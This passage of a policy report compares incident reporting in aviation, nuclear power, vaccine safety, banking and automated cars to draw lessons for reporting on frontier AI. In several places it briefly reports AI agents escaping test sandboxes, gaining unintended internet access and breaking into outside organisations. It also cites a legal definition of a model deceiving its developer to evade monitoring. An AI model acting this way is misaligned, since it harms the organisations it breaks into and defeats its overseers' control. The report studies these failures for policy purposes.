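The FAA had also known about the confusion for years. In December 1970 it sent controllers an internal notice saying that pilots and controllers seemed to misunderstand these altitudes. It planned to put the guidance into its handbooks, and cancelled the notice the following June. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to resolve the problem in time as a contributing cause of the crash.

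### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The nuclear case is even closer. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The water level rose in one part of the system while the pressure fell, and the operators, apparently reassured by the level, interfered with the emergency cooling. The event did no serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

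Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators made the same mistake and cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water escaped for more than two hours, and the reactor core suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the water on. It put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant, and higher if they couldn't.

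Several people had foreseen this. Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had investigated Davis-Besse. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, separately analysed the problem, and his work reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told the companies running the plants what their operators should do.

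A legal duty to report would have changed little in either case, because the regulator already knew. The TWA pilots and the Three Mile Island operators needed someone with the information to pass it on to them. For AI, the two accidents support creating an office that must send warnings to everyone at risk more than they support a strict reporting deadline for developers.

People also picked out these cases afterwards. An investigator who starts from a crash can often find an earlier event that resembles it, but an official reading reports before the crash has to recognise that event among many others that will lead to nothing. United's staff looked at the relevant near miss and thought a reminder was enough. Another pilot received a similar clearance into Dulles on the morning of the crash, asked the controller for the minimum safe altitude and landed without trouble. He had made no mistake,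 so he had nothing to report, although his question was evidence of the same danger.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

Witnesses told the NTSB that people had kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA announced a reporting programme in May 1975, but realised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting it, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which researches aviation and has no power over pilots' licences, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs with FAA funding, opened in April 1976.

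A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can describe what happened on a form and send it to NASA. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can do the same, according to NASA ASRS. Analysts with aviation experience read her report, looking first for hazards that need quick attention, and may phone her for details. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form with her name and returns it to her as proof that she reported. It removes identifying details from the rest so that nobody can trace the report to her. The analysts code the report by subject and may add it to a public database.

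If a hazard looks urgent, NASA sends an alert to whoever can deal with it. Its alerts in 1996 included ones about confusing taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport and the failure of an autopilot gyroscope on a Boeing 747. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* says that NASA doesn't verify reports, so the recipient has to investigate and decide whether to act. In its first 20 years, the system issued more than 2,500 alerts from over 338,000 reports, or about one for every 135. The other reports were still useful for research and for a monthly safety newsletter.

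The system received 2,568 reports in March 1996, about 70% of them from airline pilots. In 2025, it averaged 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service.

The FAA gives pilots some legal protection in return for reporting, under Advisory Circular 00-46. It will not fine a pilot or suspend her licence for breaking a rule if she did so inadvertently, reported it to NASA within 10 days, and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots who were unqualified or incompetent, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. A separate regulation stops the FAA from using other reports as evidence against the people who filed them.

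The 10-day limit gives pilots a reason to report immediately, before they know whether the FAA has noticed anything. That probably explains part of the volume of reports. It also means the database contains many small mistakes that people reported mainly to protect themselves, so officials can't treat the number of reports on a subject as a measure of how dangerous it is.

### Accident investigators who do not regulate

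Accidents have a separate, compulsory reporting system. Airlines must notify the NTSB immediately, and the first notice covers little more than the aircraft's location, what happened, the weather and the damage. Ortega explains that airlines must also report some events that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight, a crew member too ill to work, or an engine that throws out debris other than through the exhaust.

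The NTSB then investigates, but it can't write rules or punish anyone. After Flight 514 it studied cockpit recordings and radar data, heard witnesses, and published its findings within a year, with 14 recommendations to the FAA. Because it is independent of the FAA, it could conclude that the regulator shared responsibility for the crash. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, another outside body, also criticized the NRC. An agency investigating an accident that happened under its own rules would have found it harder to reach those conclusions, or at least to publish them.

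AI has no equivalent. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack worked at OpenAI's invitation, on a period that OpenAI chose.

The two aviation systems complement each other. NASA receives a very large number of short, unchecked accounts, so it can notice when pilots keep misreading the same sign. The NTSB examines a small number of serious events closely enough to establish their causes.

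### How nuclear plants report

A nuclear plant reports to its own regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and has less choice about reporting. The operator must notify the NRC within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an event, depending on its severity, and keep the agency informed of further developments. For significant events, it must also send a written report within 60 days explaining the cause and what it has done to prevent a repeat. The NRC publishes most of these written reports.

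The rules define many of the events by what happens to specific equipment. For example, an operator must report when the reactor's shutdown system or emergency cooling activates. Ortega cites a plant that notified the NRC in 2024 because its secondary containment, a barrier that would help keep in radioactive material after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. The operator didn't need to estimate how close the plant had come to disaster, because the rule named the barrier.

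A list like this can only include what its drafters think is dangerous. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system and paid too little attention to small leaks. A government study published in 1974 had already found that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could have the same consequences. An NRC list written in 1977 might easily have left them out.

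The industry dealt with the other failure, that operators didn't hear about each other's mistakes. In December 1979 the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of events at their plants, picks out the important ones and sends the lessons to every operator, so operators no longer have to wait for the manufacturer or the NRC to tell them about an event like the one at Davis-Besse. INPO also sends teams to inspect plants, and keeps their findings confidential so that staff will speak openly.

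The Frontier Model Forum has a similar role among AI developers, but its members have more reason to withhold information. Most American power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so admitting a mistake gave no advantage to a rival. They also knew that one more accident could turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country. AI developers may come to see a disaster as a similar threat to them all, but for now they compete for the same customers.

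### Whether reporting made flying safer

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) claimed in its 1996 history that it had saved lives "without any doubt", but it cited no study. A director at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) calls it one of the most effective tools for finding safety trends before they cause accidents. People who use the system every day can judge well whether its reports are helpful, but they are less able to tell how many accidents it has prevented, and they have an interest in keeping it funded.

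Accident rates can't show whether reporting near misses prevents accidents. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* notes that accidents have declined over 20 years even though people fly more hours, but aircraft, training and regulation have also improved over that period. Werfelman (2024), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes how the crash of Flight 514 led to calls for confidential reporting, for systems that warn pilots about the terrain ahead, and for changes in how controllers talk to pilots. Terrain warnings would prevent some crashes into mountains even without any reporting.

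A better test would compare similar airlines, or similar countries, that started reporting at different times. Even then, fatal accidents are so rare that the effect would be hard to see. Suppose a country has two fatal accidents a year and reporting prevents one in ten. Over a decade, the expected number would fall from 20 to 18, but chance alone commonly shifts a count of about 20 by four or five. Reporting could therefore be well worth doing even if accident figures showed no clear drop.

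The number of reports doesn't help much either, because it can fall when people make fewer mistakes or when they stop admitting them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a reporting programme for charter operators, and regulatory violations in its reports fell from six in January 2025 to none in June. The foundation suggested that better training, milder weather or lower employee participation might be responsible, AIN reported. By the end of the year it had recorded 2,079 reports of 1,458 events, a decline it considered encouraging, though it also promised to watch for "reporting fatigue".

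It is easier to show that reporting removes hazards than that it prevents accidents. If pilots tell NASA that an airport's signs are confusing and the airport replaces them, reporting has removed a hazard, even if nobody can say whether it prevented a crash. In nuclear power, the larger reforms mostly followed accidents. According to Ortega, the NRC wrote new fire rules in 1980 after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and put at least two NRC inspectors in every plant after Three Mile Island. The agency did much less with the Davis-Besse report, which it had for 18 months.

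### How closely AI resembles these industries

Ortega argues that AI law should copy the reporting rules of aviation and nuclear power because a disaster in any of these fields could kill thousands of people quickly. That danger is a good reason to want a reporting system, but it doesn't show that one would work. The warnings before Flight 514 and Three Mile Island were valuable because the same failure was likely to recur at another airline or plant. The two airlines were using the same approach to the same runway, and the two plants had the same make of reactor.

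In one respect, reporting should be even more useful for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because every copy of a model is identical and a fault that one customer finds is present in all of them. But two companies with the same model may run very different systems. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent when given tools and lasting memory. Developers also replace their models often, whereas a reactor runs for decades. By the time officials circulate a lesson about one model's behavior, most users may have moved to another.

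Lessons about how developers test their models should last longer than lessons about a particular model. Several versions of Claude broke into outside organisations in 2026, and the same fault, unintended internet access, affected the tests of all of them. Aviation-style sharing would probably help AI developers most with lessons of this kind.

The small number of developers is a greater difficulty. METR's list of AI agent incidents had 44 entries, and ASRS receives that many reports in about three hours. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands of others. If only six companies trained frontier models, removing a company's name from a report would still leave each of its rivals with only five candidates, and the technical details would often identify the right one. With so few events, officials would also struggle to find trends, but they would have time to investigate each serious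 one properly. A government setting up its first AI reporting system should therefore probably look to the NTSB as a model before ASRS.

ASRS also depends on reports from individuals, while most proposals for AI would collect them from companies. A closer copy would let the engineer who was on call when an alert came in write directly to a neutral office, but it is less clear what that office could offer her in return. Pilots value the protection ASRS offers because the FAA can take away their licences. AI engineers need no licence, so the government has no comparable penalty to waive. An engineer is more likely to worry about being punished by her employer, so laws that protect whistleblowers would help her more than an immunity rule.

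AI incidents are also harder to define. The NRC can require a report whenever emergency cooling activates because every plant it regulates has it and everyone agrees what it is for. People who write about AI incidents still disagree about whether an incident has to involve harm. They might agree sooner on a few specific events in testing, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment, and leave the general definition until later.

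It is also unclear who would act on the reports. The FAA could rewrite its approach procedures, and the NRC could order changes at a plant. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that a system for reporting harmful events would uncover, and that reviewing their powers would show where they need new ones. Relying on existing regulators is reasonable for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but no existing agency has a clear power to make a developer change how it confines an AI agent during a test.

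Many scholars doubt that AI policymakers can learn much from nuclear power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that try to draw such lessons. The usual objections are that officials can't monitor software as they monitor uranium, that private companies lead AI development, that AI changes too fast, and that people don't agree on how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two fields aren't much alike, because it can show what to avoid. At Davis-Besse, for example, the regulator investigated a near miss involving a valve but didn't warn others at risk. An AI regulator that did the same would do little to prevent a repeat.

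### Whether to separate reports from liability

Aviation also suggests that AI law should keep reporting separate from legal blame. People in aviation stayed silent before 1975 because they feared punishment, and once they had some protection they sent hundreds of thousands of reports. AI companies have a similar fear, which McGregor largely blamed for their reluctance to contribute to the AI Incident Database. If a report could not be used as evidence against the developer that wrote it, the developer would have less reason to delay it or to have lawyers remove anything useful.

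But aviation separates reporting from liability less than this argument assumes. ASRS protects individuals from FAA penalties for honest mistakes. It doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits by passengers, and it excludes accidents. A law that shielded an AI developer from lawsuits by people its model had harmed would go much further than ASRS does.

Pilots also risk their own lives in a crash, so they have a reason to be careful even when the law shields them from punishment. An AI developer whose agent breaks into a hospital's network suffers mainly through lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. Shielding the developer from lawsuits and fines would remove much of its incentive to prevent the break-in.

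It would also be difficult to decide which AI failures were inadvertent, though this is easy when a pilot drifts 300 feet from her assigned altitude. OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June 2026 and let the test continue. One could call that an honest mistake, because they didn't understand what the agents were doing, or a deliberate choice.

As Hatz describes, nuclear law often makes a plant's operator liable for an accident, limits the amount it owes, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. An operator that has to pay whether or not it was careless has less to lose by admitting carelessness. Lawmakers could try this for AI, although insurers would struggle to price disasters that have never happened.

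A more modest version of the aviation rule avoids most of these objections. Federal law bars people suing for damages after an accident from using the NTSB's report as evidence, but they can still prove the same facts with maintenance records or testimony. An AI safe harbour law could likewise keep a developer's incident report out of court while leaving the developer's logs available to the people harmed. The developer would then gain nothing in court by not reporting, and could still be held liable for the harm.

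## What medicines, banks and automated cars show about too few and too many reports

Nobody can say for certain that a pilot's report prevented a particular crash. Medicine has a clearer case, in which a few reports led officials to a real danger less than a year after a product went on sale. Researchers in medicine and banking have also studied how reporting systems can fail when people file too many reports or don't file the ones the system needs.

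### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

On 31 August 1998 the US government licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Anyone who suspected a side effect could report it to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run. Manufacturers had to pass on any reports they received, but doctors did not have to file any. By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. All the infants recovered, though eight needed surgery to unfold the bowel.

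Some infants get intussusception without any vaccine. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published that July, worked out how many cases to expect by chance. New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants a year with the condition for every 100,000 in the population. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of the vaccine. In the week after each dose, one would therefore expect a total of

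1,500,000 × 1/52 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15 cases.

VAERS had reports of only 11 infants who received the vaccine before June and fell ill within a week. An official who only compared 11 with 15 would have seen nothing wrong.

The CDC recommended postponing the vaccine anyway. It knew that VAERS received only some of the real cases, and if half were missing, the true number was about 22. It had also checked two sources that didn't depend on anyone deciding to file a report. At Kaiser Permanente, a health provider in northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infants a year, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants. In Minnesota, the rate after vaccination was 292. Both rates rested on very few cases, and the Californian difference could have been due to chance, but all the evidence suggested a higher risk after vaccination. Waiting would do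 little harm, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

The suspicion was right. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) compared 429 infants with the condition in 19 states with similar healthy infants. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the added risk at one or two cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

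VAERS staff knew to look for intussusception because the first warning had come from trials before the licence. In those trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed the condition, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance, but the manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert, and VAERS got a dedicated search term for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

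Even a correct warning can lead to serious harm. Rotavirus killed about 20 American children a year, and doctors could prevent most severe complications by giving fluids. Worldwide, it killed an estimated 600,000. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* points out that withdrawing the vaccine delayed efforts to control rotavirus in other countries. American officials made a reasonable decision for American infants, but for a child in a poor country the risk from the vaccine was probably much smaller than the risk from the virus.

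The CDC could interpret 15 reports because it knew how many doses doctors had given and how common the condition was without the vaccine. An official who receives 15 reports of AI agents leaving their test environments has no comparable figures. Developers could supply part of this information by stating how many test runs they searched, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it reported unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 runs.

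### How much goes unreported

*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) compared VAERS with two other studies of the same vaccine and estimated that VAERS had received 47% of the intussusception cases. The share was presumably lower when the CDC issued its warning. *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (Zanardi, Haber and colleagues, 2001) counted 98 confirmed cases in VAERS by December 1999. Doctors had largely stopped giving the vaccine in July, so most of the cases reported after the warning had probably already happened by then.

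A result of 47% is good by the standards of medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. Doctors reported serious reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, a median of 85% still went unreported.

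The share of cases that get reported also varies, which makes counts hard to compare. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) estimated that VAERS received reports of 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, after ordinary flu vaccine and 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. Anaphylaxis is equally easy to recognise after either vaccine, so doctors were probably watching the new, much-discussed one more closely. Press attention similarly distorts counts of AI incidents.

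In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 studies, mostly surveys, of why health workers don't report harmful reactions to medicines. In 86% of the studies, health workers didn't know what to report or how, and many believed that only serious or unexpected reactions counted. In 85%, they put the report off, forgot it or lacked the time. Fear of a lawsuit came up in 29% and lack of feedback in 9%. These are percentages of studies that mentioned a reason, not of health workers who gave it, so they show only roughly how common each reason is. In the few studies that mentioned lack of feedback, an average of 29% of respondents gave it as a reason. Training increased reporting, but the effect wore off, so hospitals would have to repeat it.

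AI developers would not necessarily fail to report 94% of incidents too. Most of the missing drug reports are ones that busy individuals could have filed voluntarily, whereas a developer can hire people just to report incidents, and a government can fine it if it doesn't. But a developer's staff may stay silent for much the same reasons. The OpenAI staff who saw agents misusing a server in June 2026 judged the activity too minor to stop a test, much as a doctor might judge a rash too minor to report. Fear of legal consequences had no obvious part in their decision. A safe harbour would not prevent that kind of silence, though a short list of reportable events and regular training might.

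### Why banks report too much

Banks, by contrast, file too many reports. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. The rules leave "suspicious" vague so that criminals can't work out how to avoid being reported. The government can fine a bank for missing a suspicious transaction, but not for reporting an innocent one.

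Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a mathematical model of how banks report suspected money laundering. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and chooses whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves money laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

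Consider a transaction that looks innocent. The bank will report it anyway if the fine it expects for staying silent is larger than the cost of a report. It therefore starts reporting everything once the fine exceeds

F = c ÷ (b × I),

where *c* is the cost of filing a report, *b* is the chance that an innocent-looking transaction is really money laundering, and *I* is the chance that the government would uncover it without a report. To take some invented numbers, suppose that a report costs $100, that one innocent-looking transaction in 1,000 is money laundering, and that the government would uncover 10% of unreported cases. The limit is then $100 ÷ (0.001 × 0.1), or $1 million. With any larger fine, the bank protects itself by reporting every transaction, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported none. Takáts calls this "crying wolf".

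In the model, small fines help because the bank wouldn't monitor without them, but larger fines lead to fewer prosecutions once they pass the limit. The limit falls when the government investigates harder, since the bank is then more likely to be fined for not reporting. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as a crime becomes more harmful, the reverse of what most legislators would do.

Cheaper reporting also lowers the limit. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached $100,000. This is a concern for AI because a developer could have its own model draft a report on every odd thing an agent did, at almost no cost.

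Takáts offered some evidence from the United States. The annual number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines increased. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This pattern fits the model, but it also fits other explanations, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after the attacks of September 2001. More direct evidence comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives the reports. In testimony in 2005, FinCEN complained that banks increasingly believed the way to avoid trouble was to file more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

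The number of reports has kept growing. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). If each report took half an hour to read, FinCEN would need about 800 people reading eight hours a day, every day of the year, to read them all.

### Evidence that the bank reports are useful

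FinCEN disputes that the reports are wasted. FinCEN (2024) counted over 25,000 people at 472 agencies with access to its database, and FinCEN (2025) recorded more than 2.3 million searches in fiscal year 2024. Agencies nominated 37 cases for one of FinCEN's annual awards, in which investigators had used more than 8,500 reports from 339 institutions.

Award nominations are a selection of the best cases, and we can't tell from the number of searches how many turned up anything useful. Still, people probably wouldn't search the database 2.3 million times if it weren't useful. The figures suggest that investigators treat the reports as an archive. A detective who already has a suspect looks up the name and may find a report that a bank filed three years ago and no one had read. This is a good use of reports, and more reports can mean more matches. But it doesn't help with early warning, because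 that requires somebody to notice the report before there is a suspect.

A study from Italy gives stronger evidence against the crying-wolf theory. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that the authorities had inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks they had not. After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports. Italy's anti-money-laundering authority rates every report for risk, and high-risk and low-risk reports rose by similar amounts. If the banks had merely been protecting themselves, the extra reports should have been mostly weak ones. Most of the effect came from inspections that led to some disciplinary action, which could be as mild as a letter.

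The authorities didn't choose banks at random, so the inspected banks may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Even if the result is right, it doesn't refute Takáts, whose model predicts that pressure on banks helps only up to a point. Italian banks filed fewer than 60,000 reports a year at the time. American institutions now file more than ten times as many per person, so they may have passed the point where more pressure stops helping, which Italian banks had not yet reached.

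The Italian banks also rated the risk of each transaction they reported. After an inspection, they filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk and only 7% more that they rated low-risk, but the authority's ratings did not show the same shift. Either the banks believed they were finding riskier transactions, or they wanted to look as though they were. Either way, the banks' high-risk ratings would have been a poor basis for an official to decide which reports to read.

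### Crash reports from automated cars

The closest precedent for AI incident reporting is a crash-reporting order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued in June 2021. It covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human stays responsible, and automated driving systems such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, which do the driving themselves. As with frontier models, a fairly small number of companies build the software, many copies of it run in public, and the companies hold most of the data about what went wrong.

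Under the original order, a company had to report a crash if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it had handed control back to the driver just before the collision. The company didn't have to decide whether the software was at fault. The first report was due within a day if the crash involved a death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment or a tow truck. Companies reported minor crashes of automated driving systems monthly, however slight the damage. The order doesn't cover near misses, so a company needn't report a robotaxi that runs a red light and hits nothing.

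NHTSA published its first results in June 2022. Carmakers had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems in about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. NHTSA warned that the figures took no account of how many cars each company had on the road or how far they had driven. Reports also cover crashes in which another driver hits a robotaxi from behind, and a manufacturer and an operator may both report the same crash. Companies also differed in how they learned of crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some competitors heard of a crash only if a customer complained. The company with the best monitoring can therefore look the worst even if its system isn't the most dangerous, and this may be as true of Anthropic as of Tesla.

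Collecting data automatically doesn't guarantee prompt reports either. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

NHTSA reduced the reporting burden in June 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash, stopped requiring reports of minor automated-driving crashes that caused less than $1,000 of damage, and no longer required a report of a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. The first two changes seem sensible, because NHTSA uses the reports mainly to find defects. Four extra days rarely matter for that, and a scratched bumper reveals little about the software. The third change loses more useful information, because a car hitting a barrier hard enough to need towing, even if nobody is hurt, is the sort of event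 that could warn of a fatal crash.

### What Cruise left out

A prompt report can still mislead. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise sent NHTSA a report the next day and a fuller one within ten days, as the order then required, but neither mentioned the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff had planned to play a video of the crash at those meetings and let officials see the dragging for themselves. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed it out.

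California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine.

The trigger and the deadline both worked in this case, since Cruise knew it had to report the crash and did so on time. But it left out the most important fact, that the robotaxi had pulled over with a person under the car. That fact revealed a fault in Cruise's software, whereas another driver had caused the first collision. A form with a specific question about what the vehicle did after the impact would have made the omission harder, because Cruise would have had to answer falsely or leave the question blank.

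Officials also had ways to catch the omission, because the crash happened on a public street, firefighters had to free the victim, and there was a video. If an AI agent did something comparable inside a developer's own network, the developer's logs might be the only record. An AI reporting law therefore needs a right to inspect company logs even more than the crash-reporting order does.

### When a large number of reports does harm

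An example, again with invented numbers, shows when more reports make officials worse off. Suppose an AI incident office has enough staff to read 100 reports a month. With a high reporting threshold, it receives 100 reports a month, ten of them serious. The staff read every report and find all ten serious ones.

Now suppose that the government lowers the threshold. The office receives 2,000 reports, 15 of them serious, so there are five serious cases that developers would previously have kept to themselves. If the staff read 100 reports at random, they will find on average

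15 × 100/2,000 = 0.75

serious cases. There is a 46% chance that they will find none at all. The government has asked for more information and now knows much less.

Suppose instead that the office first sorts the reports by urgency (triage), and 80% of the serious cases land in the top 100. The staff then find 12 serious cases, two more than under the high threshold. Lowering the threshold helps if more than two-thirds of the serious cases land in the top 100, and makes things worse if fewer do.

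| | Reports received | Serious cases among them | Serious cases found by reading 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Low threshold, reading at random | 2,000 | 15 | 0.75 on average |
| Low threshold, with good triage | 2,000 | 15 | 12 |

Whether a large number of reports does harm therefore depends mostly on triage. An office that can't yet sort reports should start with a high threshold and lower it later. How easily the office can reach 80% is an open question. VAERS staff could search for intussusception because it had come up in the trials. Staff can't search for a danger that nobody has anticipated, so reports of it might well be ranked near the bottom. The office could guard against this by picking ten of the 100 reports it reads each month at random from those it would otherwise skip, which would also give it an idea of how often the sorting fails.

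A language model could do the first sorting of reports cheaply. The office would have to compare its sorting with that of human readers, and would be unwise to use a developer's model to rank reports about that model.

### Few developers and very many agent actions

Vague reporting rules lead doctors to report too little and banks to report too much. A doctor who isn't sure whether a drug caused a rash says nothing because she faces little risk for not reporting it, while a bank that isn't sure about a transfer files a report because it may have to pay millions if it doesn't. An AI law with a vague trigger and a heavy fine for missed reports would probably make developers report too much, as banks do. If developers also feared that a candid report would be used against them in court, they might file many reports with very little in them, which would be worse than what happens in either medicine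 or banking.

The effort of filing also affects how many reports arrive. A form that takes an hour discourages a doctor from reporting, while an automated one lets a bank file thousands of reports. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report, because extra reports make the others less useful. A fee would be a mistake in a new system for reporting AI incidents, where too few reports are at first a bigger concern than too many. Telling those who file what happened to their reports is a safer remedy for both problems, since it gives doctors a reason to keep reporting and could show banks which reports nobody needs.

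The small number of frontier developers makes this easier. Even among thousands of American financial institutions, the ten largest filers submitted about 48% of suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. An official could call every frontier developer in an afternoon, explain which of last month's reports were useful, and ask any developer that sent none how thoroughly it had looked for incidents.

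The larger problem is how many things agents do. If a law had required a report for every transcript with signs of internet access, Anthropic's search of its records would have produced 9.2 million reports. If the law had required one for every outside organisation that an agent broke into, officials would have received four, all after the damage. Requiring one report per underlying fault, such as a batch of tests with an internet connection they weren't supposed to have, would have produced only a few reports, and could have warned officials before a break-in if Anthropic had noticed the connection.

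How developers group events into reports may therefore matter as much as the threshold for reporting. If OpenAI had filed a separate report on each agent that used the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, officials would have learned much less than from a single account of what the agents were doing together. For minor events, a developer could send a monthly count and the number of agent runs it had checked, much as robotaxi companies report minor crashes monthly. This would give officials figures similar to those the CDC used to interpret the cases of 15 sick infants.

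Fines should follow the same distinction. A developer that miscounts minor events by a few hundred has done little harm, and a heavy fine would only encourage it to report everything. Heavy fines should be for a developer that knowingly leaves out an important fact, as Cruise did.

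## How the first legal reporting duties have worked

California has required developers of frontier models to report their most serious incidents since 1 January 2026, when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect. The EU has had a similar duty since August 2025, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first big test of these rules. California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU.

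### How California arrived at its law

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. In their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "trust but verify" approach. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the report's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, a less strict bill that Wiener also wrote, contains all three.

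California's law makes less information public than the report that inspired it suggested. *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, describes the report's suggestion that the state could keep a public registry of AI incidents, like those for aircraft and medicines. The Legislature instead exempted incident reports from the state's public records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety. The public will get an annual summary without names.

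The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes the early-warning argument in its opening findings, which say that prompt reports let the government respond if a model develops capabilities that may threaten the public. But the reporting duty it creates applies mostly to events that have already injured someone.

### What California requires

The law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

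- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury. (The weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

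A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

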